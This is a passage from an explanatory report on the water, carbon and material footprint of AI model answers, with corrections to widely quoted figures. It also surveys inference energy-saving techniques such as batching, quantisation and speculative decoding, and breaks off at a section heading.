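Each answer uses 16.9 mL of water in total, so a 500 mL bottle is enough for about 30 answers. The number of answers per bottle varies by location, from 70 in Ireland to 10 or 11 in Washington state.

Nearly nine-tenths of this water evaporates at power plants and reservoirs rather than at data centres, and the estimate for reservoirs is the least certain. Li and colleagues took their power-plant factors from a guide that, as Masanet explains, attributes all the evaporation from a dam's reservoir to electricity, even if the reservoir also supplies farms and some of the water would have evaporated without the dam. Counting only the extra evaporation caused by the dam, and dividing it equally among the reservoir's uses, cuts one American estimate for hydropower from 84 litres per kilowatt-hour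 to 4.3. Washington gets most of its electricity from dams, which is probably why the estimated water use per answer is so high there.

Li and colleagues considered 4 Wh a cautious assumption, since a model of similar size used about 16 Wh when it had to meet strict response times. Later estimates for mainstream chatbots were near 0.3 Wh. At Google's 0.24 Wh per median prompt and its water usage effectiveness (WUE), with the same factor for power-plant water use, a bottle covers about 500 median prompts. Another popular version of the claim, that one AI-written email uses a whole bottle, is even further from current figures for short answers. Undark (2025) mentions this version in a story republished from WIRED.

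### Why Google reports 0.26 mL and Mistral 45 mL

Google calculates water use from the energy that reaches its computers, so it first subtracts the building's overhead from the 0.24 Wh. Multiplying the remaining 0.22 Wh by the company's WUE of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour gives 0.25 mL. The published figure is 0.26 mL, presumably because Google rounded less in its calculation. It covers only the water that data centres consume on site.

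| Estimate | Water per answer (mL) | Water it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini prompt | 0.26 | Cooling |
| The same prompt with the American power-plant factor | 1.0 | Cooling and power plants |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-3 | 16.9 | Cooling and power plants |
| Mistral, 400-token answer | 45 | Cooling, power plants and hardware manufacture |

Elsworth and colleagues describe their result as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50 mL, but both of those include water used by power plants. Ren, one of the researchers behind the bottle estimate, and de Vries-Gao objected to this when Google's paper appeared. Sam Altman's figure for ChatGPT, about 0.3 mL or a fifteenth of a teaspoon, is so close to Google's that it probably also covers only cooling.

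*Expert Assessment*, a 2025 review of AI's environmental risks, attributes the gap between Google's and Mistral's water figures to power-plant water, but that explains only part of it. Adding this water raises Google's figure only to 1.0 mL, or to 0.5 mL with the lowest American water factor Masanet found, which excludes hydropower. Mistral reports 1.14 g of emissions for the same answer. If all of that came from electricity as carbon-intensive as the grids Google uses, the answer would have taken 3.3 Wh, and cooling and generation would have consumed about 14 mL of Mistral's 45 mL. The other 31 mL must come from chip factories, more energy on a cleaner grid, or a higher water factor for the electricity, but the per-answer totals do not show which.

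Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher who co-wrote an American government laboratory's report on data centres, now thinks the water used by power plants should not count towards a data centre's water use. He told WIRED that people rarely count it for other industries. Li and colleagues call it part of the true water cost, a phrase they took from the report Koomey co-wrote. Koomey is right that it is unfair to compare a data centre's full footprint with a golf course's tap water. But a company that switches to dry cooling uses less water on site and more at power plants, and a cooling-only figure would not show that. Reporting the two figures separately would allow fair comparisons and show such shifts.

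### Corrections to widely quoted figures

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* contained two errors about water use that many readers repeated. The larger was a claim that a data centre Google proposed in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. Hao (2025) traced the mistake to a Chilean government document that gave residents' water use in litres when the figures were actually in cubic metres (1,000 litres each). With the correct units, residents used 5.1 billion litres a year and the data centre could have used 5.3 billion, about 1.05 times as much.

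Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, D.C., had noticed that the original numbers worked out to 0.2 litres per resident per day, far less than a person needs to drink. His post, *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, also pointed out the second error. Hao had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Li and colleagues had projected that AI would withdraw that much (4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres) but consume only 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about a tenth, because power plants return most of the water they take. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and added that the water was mostly, but not all, fresh.

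Masley also misreports a figure from the paper. He writes that AI data centres worldwide would consume 150 to 280 billion litres of water on site, but in the paper this is a projection for all American data centres in 2028. The figure for AI worldwide is 90 to 140 billion litres. His point still holds because the correct figure is even smaller, about 2 per cent of the withdrawal figure.

Hao and Masley still disagree about how much water the data centre in Cerrillos, Chile, would have used. The estimate of 5.3 billion litres assumes that the site would draw its permitted maximum of 169 litres a second all year. Masley says that Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used about a fifth of a similar permit, and estimates that the Chilean site would have raised demand on the local supply network by 3 per cent. Hao replies that researchers have not agreed on how far below the permitted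 maximum to set estimates, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it sought 48 per cent more for three sites in Aragon, Spain. The maximum is the right figure for judging whether pipes and wells could meet demand on the peak day. Masley's lower figure is more realistic for a whole year's use, which is what the book compared.

### Why the place and the day matter

Water use mainly affects the people and rivers nearby, whereas carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it is released. Data centres can therefore have serious local effects even when their share of national water use is small. Masley, quoted by Willison (2025), estimates that all American data centres accounted for about 0.2 per cent of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023. According to an estimate quoted in *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), the West and Southwest have about 20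 per cent of the country's servers but about 70 per cent of the industry's water footprint when each litre is weighted by local scarcity.

Annual figures also don't show peak demand. A data centre may need hardly any cooling water for most of the year and a great deal during a heatwave, when other users need more too. Han and colleagues found that a data centre's highest daily use is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) reports that the requested peak for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 700,000 gallons (2.6 million litres) a day, about 30 times the average use of 23,000 gallons.

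Water utilities must build enough capacity to meet peak demand. Han and colleagues estimate that evaporative cooling for 100 megawatts of computers needs a reserved supply of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day. The most recent national survey, from 2006, found that American water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average of 0.84 million gallons a day to spare. In Newton County, Georgia, where a data centre asked for 6 million gallons a day, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". On Han and colleagues' baseline assumptions, data centres would account for about 1 per cent of withdrawals from American public water systems by 2030 but 4 to 7 per cent of consumption, because they evaporate about 75 per cent of the water they take, compared with about 12 per cent for other customers.

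Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told WIRED that water is not a nationwide crisis but that building AI data centres in places already short of it will be "a big problem". Cerrillos, in Chile, was probably such a place. The country had been in drought for nearly 15 years, and Google halted its data centre project there after a court ordered the company to reconsider how climate change would affect the aquifer.

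The effect of data centres on local water supplies can also be overstated. According to UNRIC, plans for a water-intensive data centre in Uruguay "coincided" with a 2023 drought that made Montevideo's tap water unsafe to drink, but the data centre was only planned at the time and was using no water. Masley calculates that it would have taken about 0.3 per cent of the municipal supply.

Google's stated policy is to use air cooling in normal operation at new data centres in areas of high water stress. This should reduce its average water use per kilowatt-hour of computing (WUE), though air cooling by itself would also raise those sites' electricity use.

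### Market-based and location-based emissions

The main dispute over carbon emissions is how to count the clean electricity that companies buy. Location-based figures use the average emissions rate of the grid that supplies the data centre. Market-based figures depend on the generators from which the company buys electricity or certificates, so a contract with a wind farm lowers them even if the local grid runs on gas.

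Google's 2024 averages were 345 g of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour location-based and 94 g market-based. Applied to the median prompt, they give:

| | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 0.24 Wh (g) | 0.023 | 0.083 |
| Making the hardware (g) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Total (g) | 0.033 | 0.093 |

Google's headline figure of 0.03 g is the market-based total. The paper includes the location-based factor but no location-based result, another omission that Ren and de Vries-Gao criticised. Google reported that emissions per median prompt fell 44-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. With location-based accounting, the fall would have been about 35-fold, nearly all of it from using less energy. The results differ because Google used emission factors from 2023 and 2024 for those two months, and its market-based factor fell by 30 per cent between those years, while its location-based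 factor fell by only 6 per cent.

Supporters of market-based accounting argue that it rewards something companies can control. A company cannot change the mix of power plants on its grid by itself, but it can promise to buy a wind farm's output for 15 years, which may persuade a bank to finance the construction. Location-based accounting would barely reflect that contribution.

Buying renewable electricity may not reduce emissions. If a company buys from an existing wind farm that would have sold its electricity anyway, the company's reported emissions fall but total emissions do not. Timing also matters. Suppose a data centre uses 100 MWh a day, half of it at night, and buys 100 MWh of solar power. Its emissions are zero on an annual balance, even though gas plants may power it after sunset. Google's ambition to run on carbon-free energy around the clock addresses this problem, but its 94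 g emissions factor is still a yearly average.

Location-based figures are harder for companies to manipulate, and readers can use them to compare companies without checking contracts. Mistral used them and recommends them for future audits, citing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main international accounting standard. However, a company that has paid for new wind farms gets the same emissions factor as a neighbour that has paid for none. A company can also lower its figure by moving to a grid full of old hydropower dams, even if the move only shifts other customers to gas.

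Location-based emissions are better for comparing prompts because differences in electricity purchasing do not obscure differences in efficiency. Market-based figures reflect the electricity a company has bought and should be reported alongside them. Google already has both emission factors, so it could calculate and publish both figures with one more multiplication.

### Average and marginal emissions

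Neither method measures how much carbon dioxide an extra prompt adds. Grid factors are usually averages, meaning total emissions divided by total electricity. Estimating the emissions from an extra prompt requires the marginal factor, which is the emissions per unit of electricity from whichever plant produces more when demand rises.

Suppose a grid gets 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear and wind, which emit nothing during operation, and 30 per cent from gas plants that emit 400 g per kilowatt-hour. Its average is 120 g per kilowatt-hour. Switching on another server adds 400 g for each kilowatt-hour it uses, because the reactors are already at full power and wind output cannot be raised, so a gas plant has to burn more fuel. But when the operator is turning off wind turbines for lack of demand, the same kilowatt-hour may add almost nothing.

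Average emission factors are suitable for dividing a grid's emissions among its customers, but marginal factors are better for deciding whether to add or move computing work. Marginal factors are harder to establish because nobody can observe what the grid would have done otherwise, and because steady growth in demand eventually changes which plants companies build.

### Mistral's life-cycle analysis

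A life-cycle analysis adds up the environmental effects of making, running and disposing of a product. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents one for Mistral Large 2, then the company's largest model. Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the result.

| | Training Mistral Large 2 | One 400-token answer |
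|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes | 1.14 g |
| Water consumption | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 mL |
| Depletion of materials (antimony equivalent) | 660 kg | 0.16 mg |

Greenhouse gas emissions are given in carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The last row measures how far mining runs down limited reserves, expressed as an equivalent amount of antimony, a scarce metal. Mining a kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kg of antimony, so training depleted reserves as much as mining about 280 kg of gold would. The total covers many metals and minerals, so the computers do not necessarily contain that much gold.

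Dividing the first column by the second gives the number of answers needed to match the impact of training, which is about 18 billion for greenhouse gases, 6 billion for water and 4 billion for materials. ChatGPT, with roughly 2.5 billion prompts a day, would pass the largest of these in about a week, while a small service might never do so. Mistral labels the first column "training" but adds that it describes the model as of January 2025 "after 18 months of usage", so it may include some answers as well.

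An answer from Mistral's assistant causes 12 times as much carbon dioxide as Google's median prompt under location-based accounting, and nearly 40 times Google's published figure. The first ratio is fairer, though it still compares a 400-token answer with a median prompt of undisclosed length. Mistral also found that the impacts of generating the same amount of text grow roughly in proportion to a model's size.

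Mistral calls the study a first approximation. Nobody had published a reliable inventory of what goes into making a GPU, so the team had to estimate the hardware's impact, which accounts for a significant part of the total. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, a second life-cycle analysis, covers Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, and includes failed training runs, early experiments and debugging.

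### Making, mining and discarding the hardware

Embodied emissions are those from making the equipment. Accountants spread them over its working life and then over the work it does:

embodied emissions per answer = emissions from manufacture ÷ (lifetime in hours × answers per hour)

If manufacturing a server emitted 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide (an invented figure) and the server runs for five years, or 43,800 hours, its embodied emissions are 91 g an hour. If it handles 220,000 prompts a day, each prompt's share is 0.01 g, which happens to match Google's result. A server that is idle half the time has twice the embodied emissions per prompt, so high utilisation reduces manufacturing emissions per prompt as well as electricity use.

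Hardware makes up about 30 per cent of the emissions from Google's median prompt under market-based accounting but only 11 per cent under location-based accounting. Hardware emissions are the same under both methods, but the market-based method counts lower emissions from electricity. As grids become cleaner, manufacture will make up more of the total, and replacing working chips with slightly more efficient ones will make less sense.

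Chip factories rinse silicon wafers with ultrapure water, and their wastewater can contain toxic chemicals. Li and colleagues cite an average water recycling rate of 45 per cent at wafer plants in Singapore. They also cite Apple's report that its supply chain accounts for 99 per cent of its water footprint, which shows how much an on-site figure can omit. But they excluded manufacture from their own estimate for GPT-3 because they could not find public data.

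The effects of mining and waste are even harder to estimate per answer. UNRIC cites a United Nations University projection that AI could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, much of which would be processed in low-income countries with few safeguards. UNRIC also says that companies mine many of the critical minerals in places with weak environmental oversight, but it gives no tonnage. Mistral's antimony figure is the only number here that links mining to a single answer, and it measures scarcity rather than pollution or harm to people living near mines.

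### Carbon, water and land together

In a UN University report published in June 2026, Aczel and colleagues argue that judging AI by carbon emissions alone can shift environmental damage to water and land. For example, switching from coal to bioenergy (burning crops or wood) cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by 70 per cent on average, but multiplies its water footprint more than 30-fold and its land footprint about 100-fold. However, AI companies mostly advertise wind, solar and nuclear power rather than bioenergy.

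Aczel and colleagues project a footprint in 2030 of 399 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 9.3 trillion litres of water and 14,500 square kilometres of land, twice the area of metropolitan Jakarta. The projection is based on the electricity use of all data centres, including those that store photographs and process bank payments. The press release, however, attributes the water use to AI and describes it as enough for the basic domestic needs of 1.3 billion people.

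The water total also depends on a high factor for water use per unit of electricity. Dividing the total by the projected electricity use, 945 billion kilowatt-hours, gives 9.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, three times the American average that Li and colleagues used. Some of the difference may be real, since grids vary, but factors this high usually include a lot of reservoir evaporation or irrigation for energy crops. Combining the highest and lowest assumptions from published studies, Masanet gets estimates of American data centres' water consumption in 2030 that differ 24-fold. The electricity forecasts account for only about a twofold difference, and the water factors account for the rest.

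### Moving agent work to cleaner hours

A grid's carbon intensity changes through the day with the supply of solar and wind power. Chat users want immediate answers, but a coding agent that works overnight can wait for cleaner power. *AgentDecarbonizer* (Yan, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that schedules an agent's calls to a remote model for cleaner hours or cleaner grids. The user sets a deadline, and a small model on the user's own computer estimates how long the task will take.

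Moving a task to another data centre partway through uses extra energy, because the new data centre does not have the stored results for the conversation so far and must process all of it again. By Yan and colleagues' energy factors, reading 100,000 cached tokens takes 18 Wh and processing them afresh takes 178 Wh. If an agent with a conversation of that length moves from California, where electricity averaged 208 g per kilowatt-hour in 2025, to Finland, at 68 g, the first call after the move emits 12 g instead of 4 g. Each later call emits about 2.5 g less than it would have in California, so the move reduces total emissions only if at least four more calls follow. The tool makes this kind of comparison before moving a task.

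Yan and colleagues tested it with 60 agent tasks, four grids and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. With a 24-hour deadline, calculated emissions were up to 57.9 per cent lower than the average for running the same work on the four grids without planning. Much of that reduction probably comes from the choice of location, since running everything in Finland would have cut emissions by 56 per cent on the 2025 averages. Waiting also helped when the deadline was long enough. Compared with picking the cleanest grid at the start and staying there, the tool cut emissions by up to 37.5 per cent with a 24-hour deadline but only 3.3 per cent with a three-hour one.

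These savings are calculated from energy factors based on an outside estimate for GPT-5 and on OpenAI's prices. The factor for new input is more than four times Couch's, which already looks too high. This casts more doubt on the absolute emissions than on the percentages, which depend mainly on the ratio between the energy factors for cached and new text. A larger weakness is that Yan and colleagues use average carbon intensity. If gas plants meet the extra demand in both California and Finland at a given hour, moving the work saves much less than the amount calculated from the averages.

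The AI company usually decides which data centre answers a request, so a tool on a user's computer can delay work more easily than it can move it to another data centre. To shift a lot of work into hours when electricity is cleaner, a company would need enough chips to handle it all then, and the emissions from manufacturing any extra chips would offset part of the gain.

Li and colleagues describe a conflict between running workloads when solar power is plentiful, to save carbon, and avoiding those hours to save water. Solar output peaks around midday, when hot air makes cooling towers evaporate more water. In Virginia, over five days in April 2022, they found almost no correlation (0.06) between the carbon and water intensity of the electricity, so scheduling based only on carbon would save power-plant water there only by chance.

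## Running the same model with less energy

A company can use less energy per answer without switching to a smaller model or asking for a shorter reply. Most methods either keep the chip busier or reduce the data it reads from memory for each token. Some slow the replies, and some reduce accuracy.

### Larger batches

When Chung and colleagues increased the batch size, so that more requests shared each reading of the parameters, the chips' energy use per token fell by a factor of three to five. The saving levels off once the chip has little spare capacity. A coding model with 30 billion parameters was close to that point at a batch size of 512 requests.

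The gain is even larger when a chip starts with a single request. In *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured 11 open models on Nvidia's H100 chip and the H200, a version with more memory. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, used 12.65 joules per token serving one request and 0.52 joules serving 64 at once, a 24-fold reduction.

Serving more requests at once slows each response. Going from 1 request to 32 lengthened the wait between a user's tokens by 9 to 34 per cent in dense models. In mixture-of-experts models the wait grew 2.5- to 4-fold, because different requests need different parts of the model and the chip has to fetch them all. Qwen3-Coder, one such model, took 5.3 milliseconds per token for one user and 25.6 when it served 64. Someone chatting would hardly notice, since that is still 39 tokens a second, faster than most people read,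 but a 7,000-token reasoning answer would take three minutes instead of 37 seconds.

Software matters as much as batch size. Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SweetSpot*, cite a comparison in which two specialised serving programs, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, used about 5 per cent as much chip energy as Transformers, a general-purpose library. Both programs use continuous batching, which makes it harder to predict how long any one reply will take.

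### Lower numerical precision

Developers usually publish a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation rounds them to fewer bits, such as 8 or 4. Halving the bits halves the memory that the parameters occupy, and recent chips also do 8-bit arithmetic faster.

Chung and colleagues compared a common 16-bit format, BF16, with an 8-bit one, FP8, at the same batch size:

| Requests per batch | Comparisons in which FP8 used less energy | Energy with FP8, range | Median |
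|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | 13% to 56% more | 30% more |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | 12% less to 32% more | 1% more |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | 29% less to no change | 11% less |

Using 8-bit floating point (FP8) adds work because the chip has to convert and rescale numbers. Small batches also leave the faster 8-bit circuits partly idle while they draw static power. One model with 480 billion parameters used more energy in FP8 at every batch size because the serving software of the time could not divide the model's work evenly among the chips.

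A quantised model leaves more memory for requests, so it can save more than 11 per cent of energy where memory was limiting the batch size. Even so, Oviedo and colleagues' energy estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model is probably too low. They divided the model's AI Energy Score result by 1.7 to allow for FP8, but these results suggest that FP8 may save nothing when a chip handles one request at a time, as in that benchmark.

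Running a model at 8-bit precision barely reduces its accuracy. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B averaged 78.9 per cent on four benchmarks at 16 bits, 78.7 per cent with FP8 (8-bit floating point) and about 75 per cent with a 4-bit format. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) describes a much larger study in which Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on three sizes of Llama 3.1. FP8 made no measurable difference, an 8-bit integer format lost 1 to 3 per cent, and 4-bit versions often came close to the 8-bit ones.

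The two 4-bit results probably differ because Kurtic and colleagues compressed only the stored parameters, while the lower scores come from also compressing the intermediate results. The rounding method matters too. In *Towards Green AI* (2026), one 4-bit method often kept the loss within 2.5 or 5 per cent while others lost much more, and larger models tolerated 4-bit precision better than small ones.

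Quantisation can have another drawback for reasoning models. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, found that quantised models often write longer chains of working even when they still reach the right answer. At 4 bits, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote 5 to 12 per cent more reasoning with four careful rounding methods, and 43 per cent more with plain rounding. At 3 bits, the increase reached 292 per cent with one method. A 30-billion-parameter model wrote 4 to 14 per cent more at 4 bits with the careful methods.

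Longer reasoning can cancel the saving from quantisation. On one set of problems the small model took 292 seconds at 4 bits and 285 seconds at 16 bits, although it normally generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast at 4 bits. Lian and colleagues measured time, not energy, and most of their tests had only 100 questions, too few to detect a loss of a point or two in accuracy. Their results are still a good reason to judge a quantised reasoning model by its energy per answer instead of its energy per token.

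### Newer chips, and more of them

Chung and colleagues compared Nvidia's B200 with the older H100, using the most efficient settings on each chip that kept the typical wait between tokens below a set limit. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons for language models, with a median saving of 35 per cent. The results ranged from 82 per cent less energy to 53 per cent more. The median saving was 15 per cent for image generation and 4 per cent for video.

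A 35 per cent energy saving means about 1.5 times as many tokens per joule. The gain in speed is larger. Oviedo and colleagues cite an industry benchmark in which a B200 produced 2.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens per second as an H100, but the B200, the newer chip, also draws more power.

Most of the exceptions for language models came when users needed fast replies. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, a 30-billion-parameter model used less energy on two H100s, which could handle 128 requests within the limit, than on one B200, which could handle 64. Some small image models also used less energy on the H100, because they left much of a B200 idle.

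Spreading a model over more chips usually speeds up replies but uses more energy, because the chips spend time exchanging data. At a fixed batch size, adding B200 chips raised the energy per token in every case, and adding H100s raised it in 93 per cent of cases.

Extra chips save energy when their memory makes a larger batch possible. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B fits on one H100, but leaves room for only 64 requests at once. Two H100s could handle 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68 per cent. A single B200 has more than twice the memory of an H100 and could handle 3,072 requests, so a second one only added overhead.

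### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding lets the model produce several tokens each time it reads its parameters. A drafter, which may be a much smaller model or a few extra layers attached to the main one, guesses the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the guesses in one pass, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and adds one token of its own. If the drafter guesses five tokens and the main model accepts three, one pass yields four tokens. Because the main model checks every guess, the text should be as good as it would have been without the drafter.

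Guesses that the model rejects still use energy. This matters little when the chip serves one person, because it would otherwise spend most of its time waiting for memory. In a large batch the chip is already busy, and checking wrong guesses takes capacity from other requests.

Ma and colleagues tested five drafting schemes and compared every run with ordinary decoding at the same batch size. With one request at a time, the best scheme for each model saved a median of 54 per cent of the chip's energy during decoding. With 64 at once, the best schemes saved 15 to 52 per cent, and some of the others used more energy than ordinary decoding. These savings are for writing code, which is easy to predict. For conversation, the best saving at 64 requests was typically 11 percentage points lower. A drafter trained for Qwen3-Coder saved 51 per cent on code but wasted energy on conversation.

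Faster replies do not always use less energy. Dutta, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies*, ran one request at a time on workstation chips. On mathematics problems, a simple speculative decoding scheme made Vicuna-7B 19 per cent faster but used about 30 per cent more energy, because two models and the software coordinating them all drew power. The best scheme made the larger Vicuna-13B 2.9 times as fast at writing code and cut its energy use by a factor of 2.5.

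Batching is usually an easier way to save energy than speculative decoding. A chip serving one request with speculative decoding used about as much energy per token as a chip serving two to eight requests at once without it. Speculative decoding is most useful when a company has promised faster replies than large batches allow. With a limit of 25 milliseconds per token, it cut the lowest achievable energy by 18 to 69 per cent for 10 of the 11 models. The other model could not meet the limit without it.

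### Separate machines for reading and writing

When one chip does both prefill and decoding, a long new prompt can delay answers already in progress. *DualScale* (2026) describes a remedy called disaggregated serving, in which one group of machines processes prompts and builds the key-value cache, then passes the cache to another group that generates the answers. The operator can size each group for its work and choose different chip settings for each.

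*A Matter of Stages* (2026) compares two ways of sharing work among three chips, using four models that accept images. In the first, each chip did all the work for a third of the requests. In the second, one chip processed the images, one read the prompts and one wrote the answers. Splitting the stages this way cut chip energy per request by 13 to 37 per cent with almost the same output.

The saving was greatest when the chips were least busy. With four requests a second for one Qwen model, the three general chips drew about 260 watts each, while the specialised ones drew 107, 143 and 262 watts. The saving for that model fell from 35 to 13 per cent at the highest load tested, so a commercial service that keeps its chips busy should expect a saving closer to 13 per cent.

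*PolyServe* (2025) notes that moving the cache between machines takes time and needs a fast network. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an attempt to split the stages within a single server. Thirty short requests ran for more than six minutes without finishing, although the same server completed the same load in seconds when each chip handled both stages. The server kept running out of chip memory and spilling data into its ordinary memory, so the failure may reflect that set-up more than a problem with splitting in general.

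### Reusing a prompt that many people share

The key-value cache also saves energy across users. If thousands of conversations begin with the same instructions, the service can process those instructions once and reuse the results without changing the answers. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains that the results stored for a token depend only on the tokens before it, so they are the same whatever the user types next. For the same reason, the shared text has to come at the start of the prompt.

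*PrefixBench-H100* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on requests that shared their first 8,192 tokens. The software reused stored results for about 92 per cent of the input, which cut the time to the first token of the answer by a factor of 5 to 6.5.

Caching probably reduces energy use by less than it reduces computation. *Context Language Models* (2026) gives an illustrative example of an agent with a 20,000-token prompt, 18,000 tokens of it already cached, and a 500-token reply. Caching avoids 87 per cent of the calculations, but most of those belong to prefill, which uses the chip efficiently, and caching does not reduce the energy used to write the reply.

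Caching saves more when the prompt is very long. Vartziotis and colleagues calculated in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* that the chips use 3.7 Wh, at the low end of their range, to re-read the cached text for a typical agent call. Processing that text from scratch would add 9.3 Wh. If the shared prompts outgrow the chip's memory, the software discards some of the stored results and has to process the corresponding text again.

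### Power and clock limits

An operator can also limit how much power a chip draws. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026), a review of 123 studies, cites two in which power caps cut energy use by 22 to 35 per cent and made answers take 5 to 22 per cent longer.

A power cap may do nothing on newer chips. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) set caps between 280 and 700 watts on an H200 that was generating text for one user. The chip drew only 150 to 215 watts, below every cap, because it was mostly waiting for memory.

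Lowering the chip's clock speed worked better. This slows the calculating circuits but leaves the memory at full speed. Reducing the clock speed from 1,980 to 780 megahertz saved roughly a quarter of the energy used in decoding, with about 1 per cent less output in most cases. The saving shrank to less than 10 per cent for models with ordinary attention when they generated very long answers in large batches, because the chip then had more calculating to do.

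These tests used models of about 4 billion parameters and a software mode that leaves the chip idle between operations, so lowering its clock speed reduces output unusually little. *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, a later paper from the same group, tested the faster mode that commercial services use. Lowering the clock to 1,500 megahertz in that mode saved 4 to 11 per cent of the energy and reduced output by 3 to 7 per cent.

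Setting a power cap too low can waste energy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* reports that capping Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 400 watts did not slow a reasoning request running alone. A 300-watt cap cut the speed by a factor of 3.1 and raised the server's energy per token by a factor of 2.5, because the rest of the server drew power for longer. When the same server handled four requests a second, the 300-watt cap used the least energy per token, but only 4 per cent less than the 400-watt cap.

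### Microsoft's estimate of 8 to 20 times

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that measures already in use or close to it could cut the energy per answer by 8 to 20 times. They give a range for each of three layers, and rerun their simulation with one layer improved at a time:

| Layer | Examples | Reduction | Median energy per standard answer, from 0.31 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and data centre | Newer chips, better cooling, power management | 1.5–2.5 times | 0.16 Wh |
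| Serving | Speculative decoding, split serving, cache management, sending easy questions to smaller models | 1.5–5 times | 0.11 Wh |
| Model | Smaller models trained on a large model's output, quantisation, mixture-of-experts designs | 1.5–10 times | 0.08 Wh |

Multiplying the top values of the ranges would give a combined factor of 125. Oviedo and colleagues reject that calculation because the measures overlap and no service could have the best of all of them. They instead multiply moderate values, which gives a lower estimate of about 8 (1.5 × 2 × 2.5) and a higher one of 20 (2 × 2.5 × 4). Multiplying the bottom values would give only 3.4, so the lower estimate is not a minimum.

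The possible saving is much smaller if the model stays the same. Without the gains from changing the model, the same values give a 3- to 5-fold reduction, and part of that comes from sending questions to smaller models. Quantisation could add something, but the 0.31 Wh starting point already assumes FP8, continuous batching and a key-value cache. Oviedo and colleagues note that Google reported a 33-fold fall in energy per median prompt over a year, but the model serving the median prompt can change, so that figure is weak evidence of what a fixed model could save.

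Several of the gains also shrink when a company combines them:

- **Speculative decoding with large batches.** Both share one reading of the parameters among more tokens, so each leaves less for the other to save.
- **Speculative decoding with a lower clock.** At batches of 16 or more, speculative decoding already pushed the chip's clock down to between 1,450 and 1,700 megahertz. A limit of 1,500 then saved no energy.
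- **Power control with split serving.** *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a combined power cap and clock limit gave 44 per cent more tokens per joule for a 70-billion-parameter model on shared chips. After the operator separated prefill from decoding, the gain was 4 per cent.

Some inputs to Microsoft's estimate measure gains in speed rather than energy savings. Microsoft credits speculative decoding with two to three times the throughput, while the best schemes in Ma and colleagues' tests cut energy use by a factor of 1.2 to 2.1 at a batch size of 64.

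Occasionally two measures reinforce each other. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, whose parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fits on one chip, which also removes the need to pass data between chips.

### Running a model on one's own computer

People run open models at home for privacy or to avoid depending on a data centre. This usually takes more energy per token than running the same model in a data centre, because each reading of the parameters serves only one user.

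Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, estimated energy use from Apple's tests of its Mac Studio desktop computer. The newest version drew about 300 watts at its peak and generated 19.69 tokens a second with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. That is at most about 15 joules per token, or 2 Wh for a 500-token answer, and the true figure is lower because the computer's average power is below its peak. Adolf expects 4-bit precision to reduce energy use by a further factor of three to four.

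Ma and colleagues' measurements of Gemma 4 31B, a slightly larger model, allow a rough comparison with a data centre. At a batch of 64, the chip used 0.52 joules per token, or about 0.9 joules after multiplying by Bahi's factor of 1.72 for the rest of the server and the building. The Mac's upper limit is about 17 times that. Even at 4 bits, the Mac would use four to six times as much energy as the data centre chip does at 16 bits. A home computer needs no cooling plant or spare machines, but avoiding those overheads saves far less energy than the difference.

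Most of the difference comes from sharing the hardware among many requests rather than from the chips. When the H100 served a single request, it used 12.65 joules per token, excluding the rest of its server, which is close to the Mac's 15. A small firm that buys a data-centre server for a handful of staff may therefore use as much energy per token as it would on a desktop computer, and the server also draws power all night.

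## What is lost by using smaller models and fewer tokens

The methods in the previous section change a model's answers little or not at all. A company can often save more energy by running a smaller model or limiting how much the model reads and writes, but some answers may then be wrong. Energy per answer is a poor guide to whether such a change is worthwhile, because wrong answers count the same as right ones.

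### Energy per solved task

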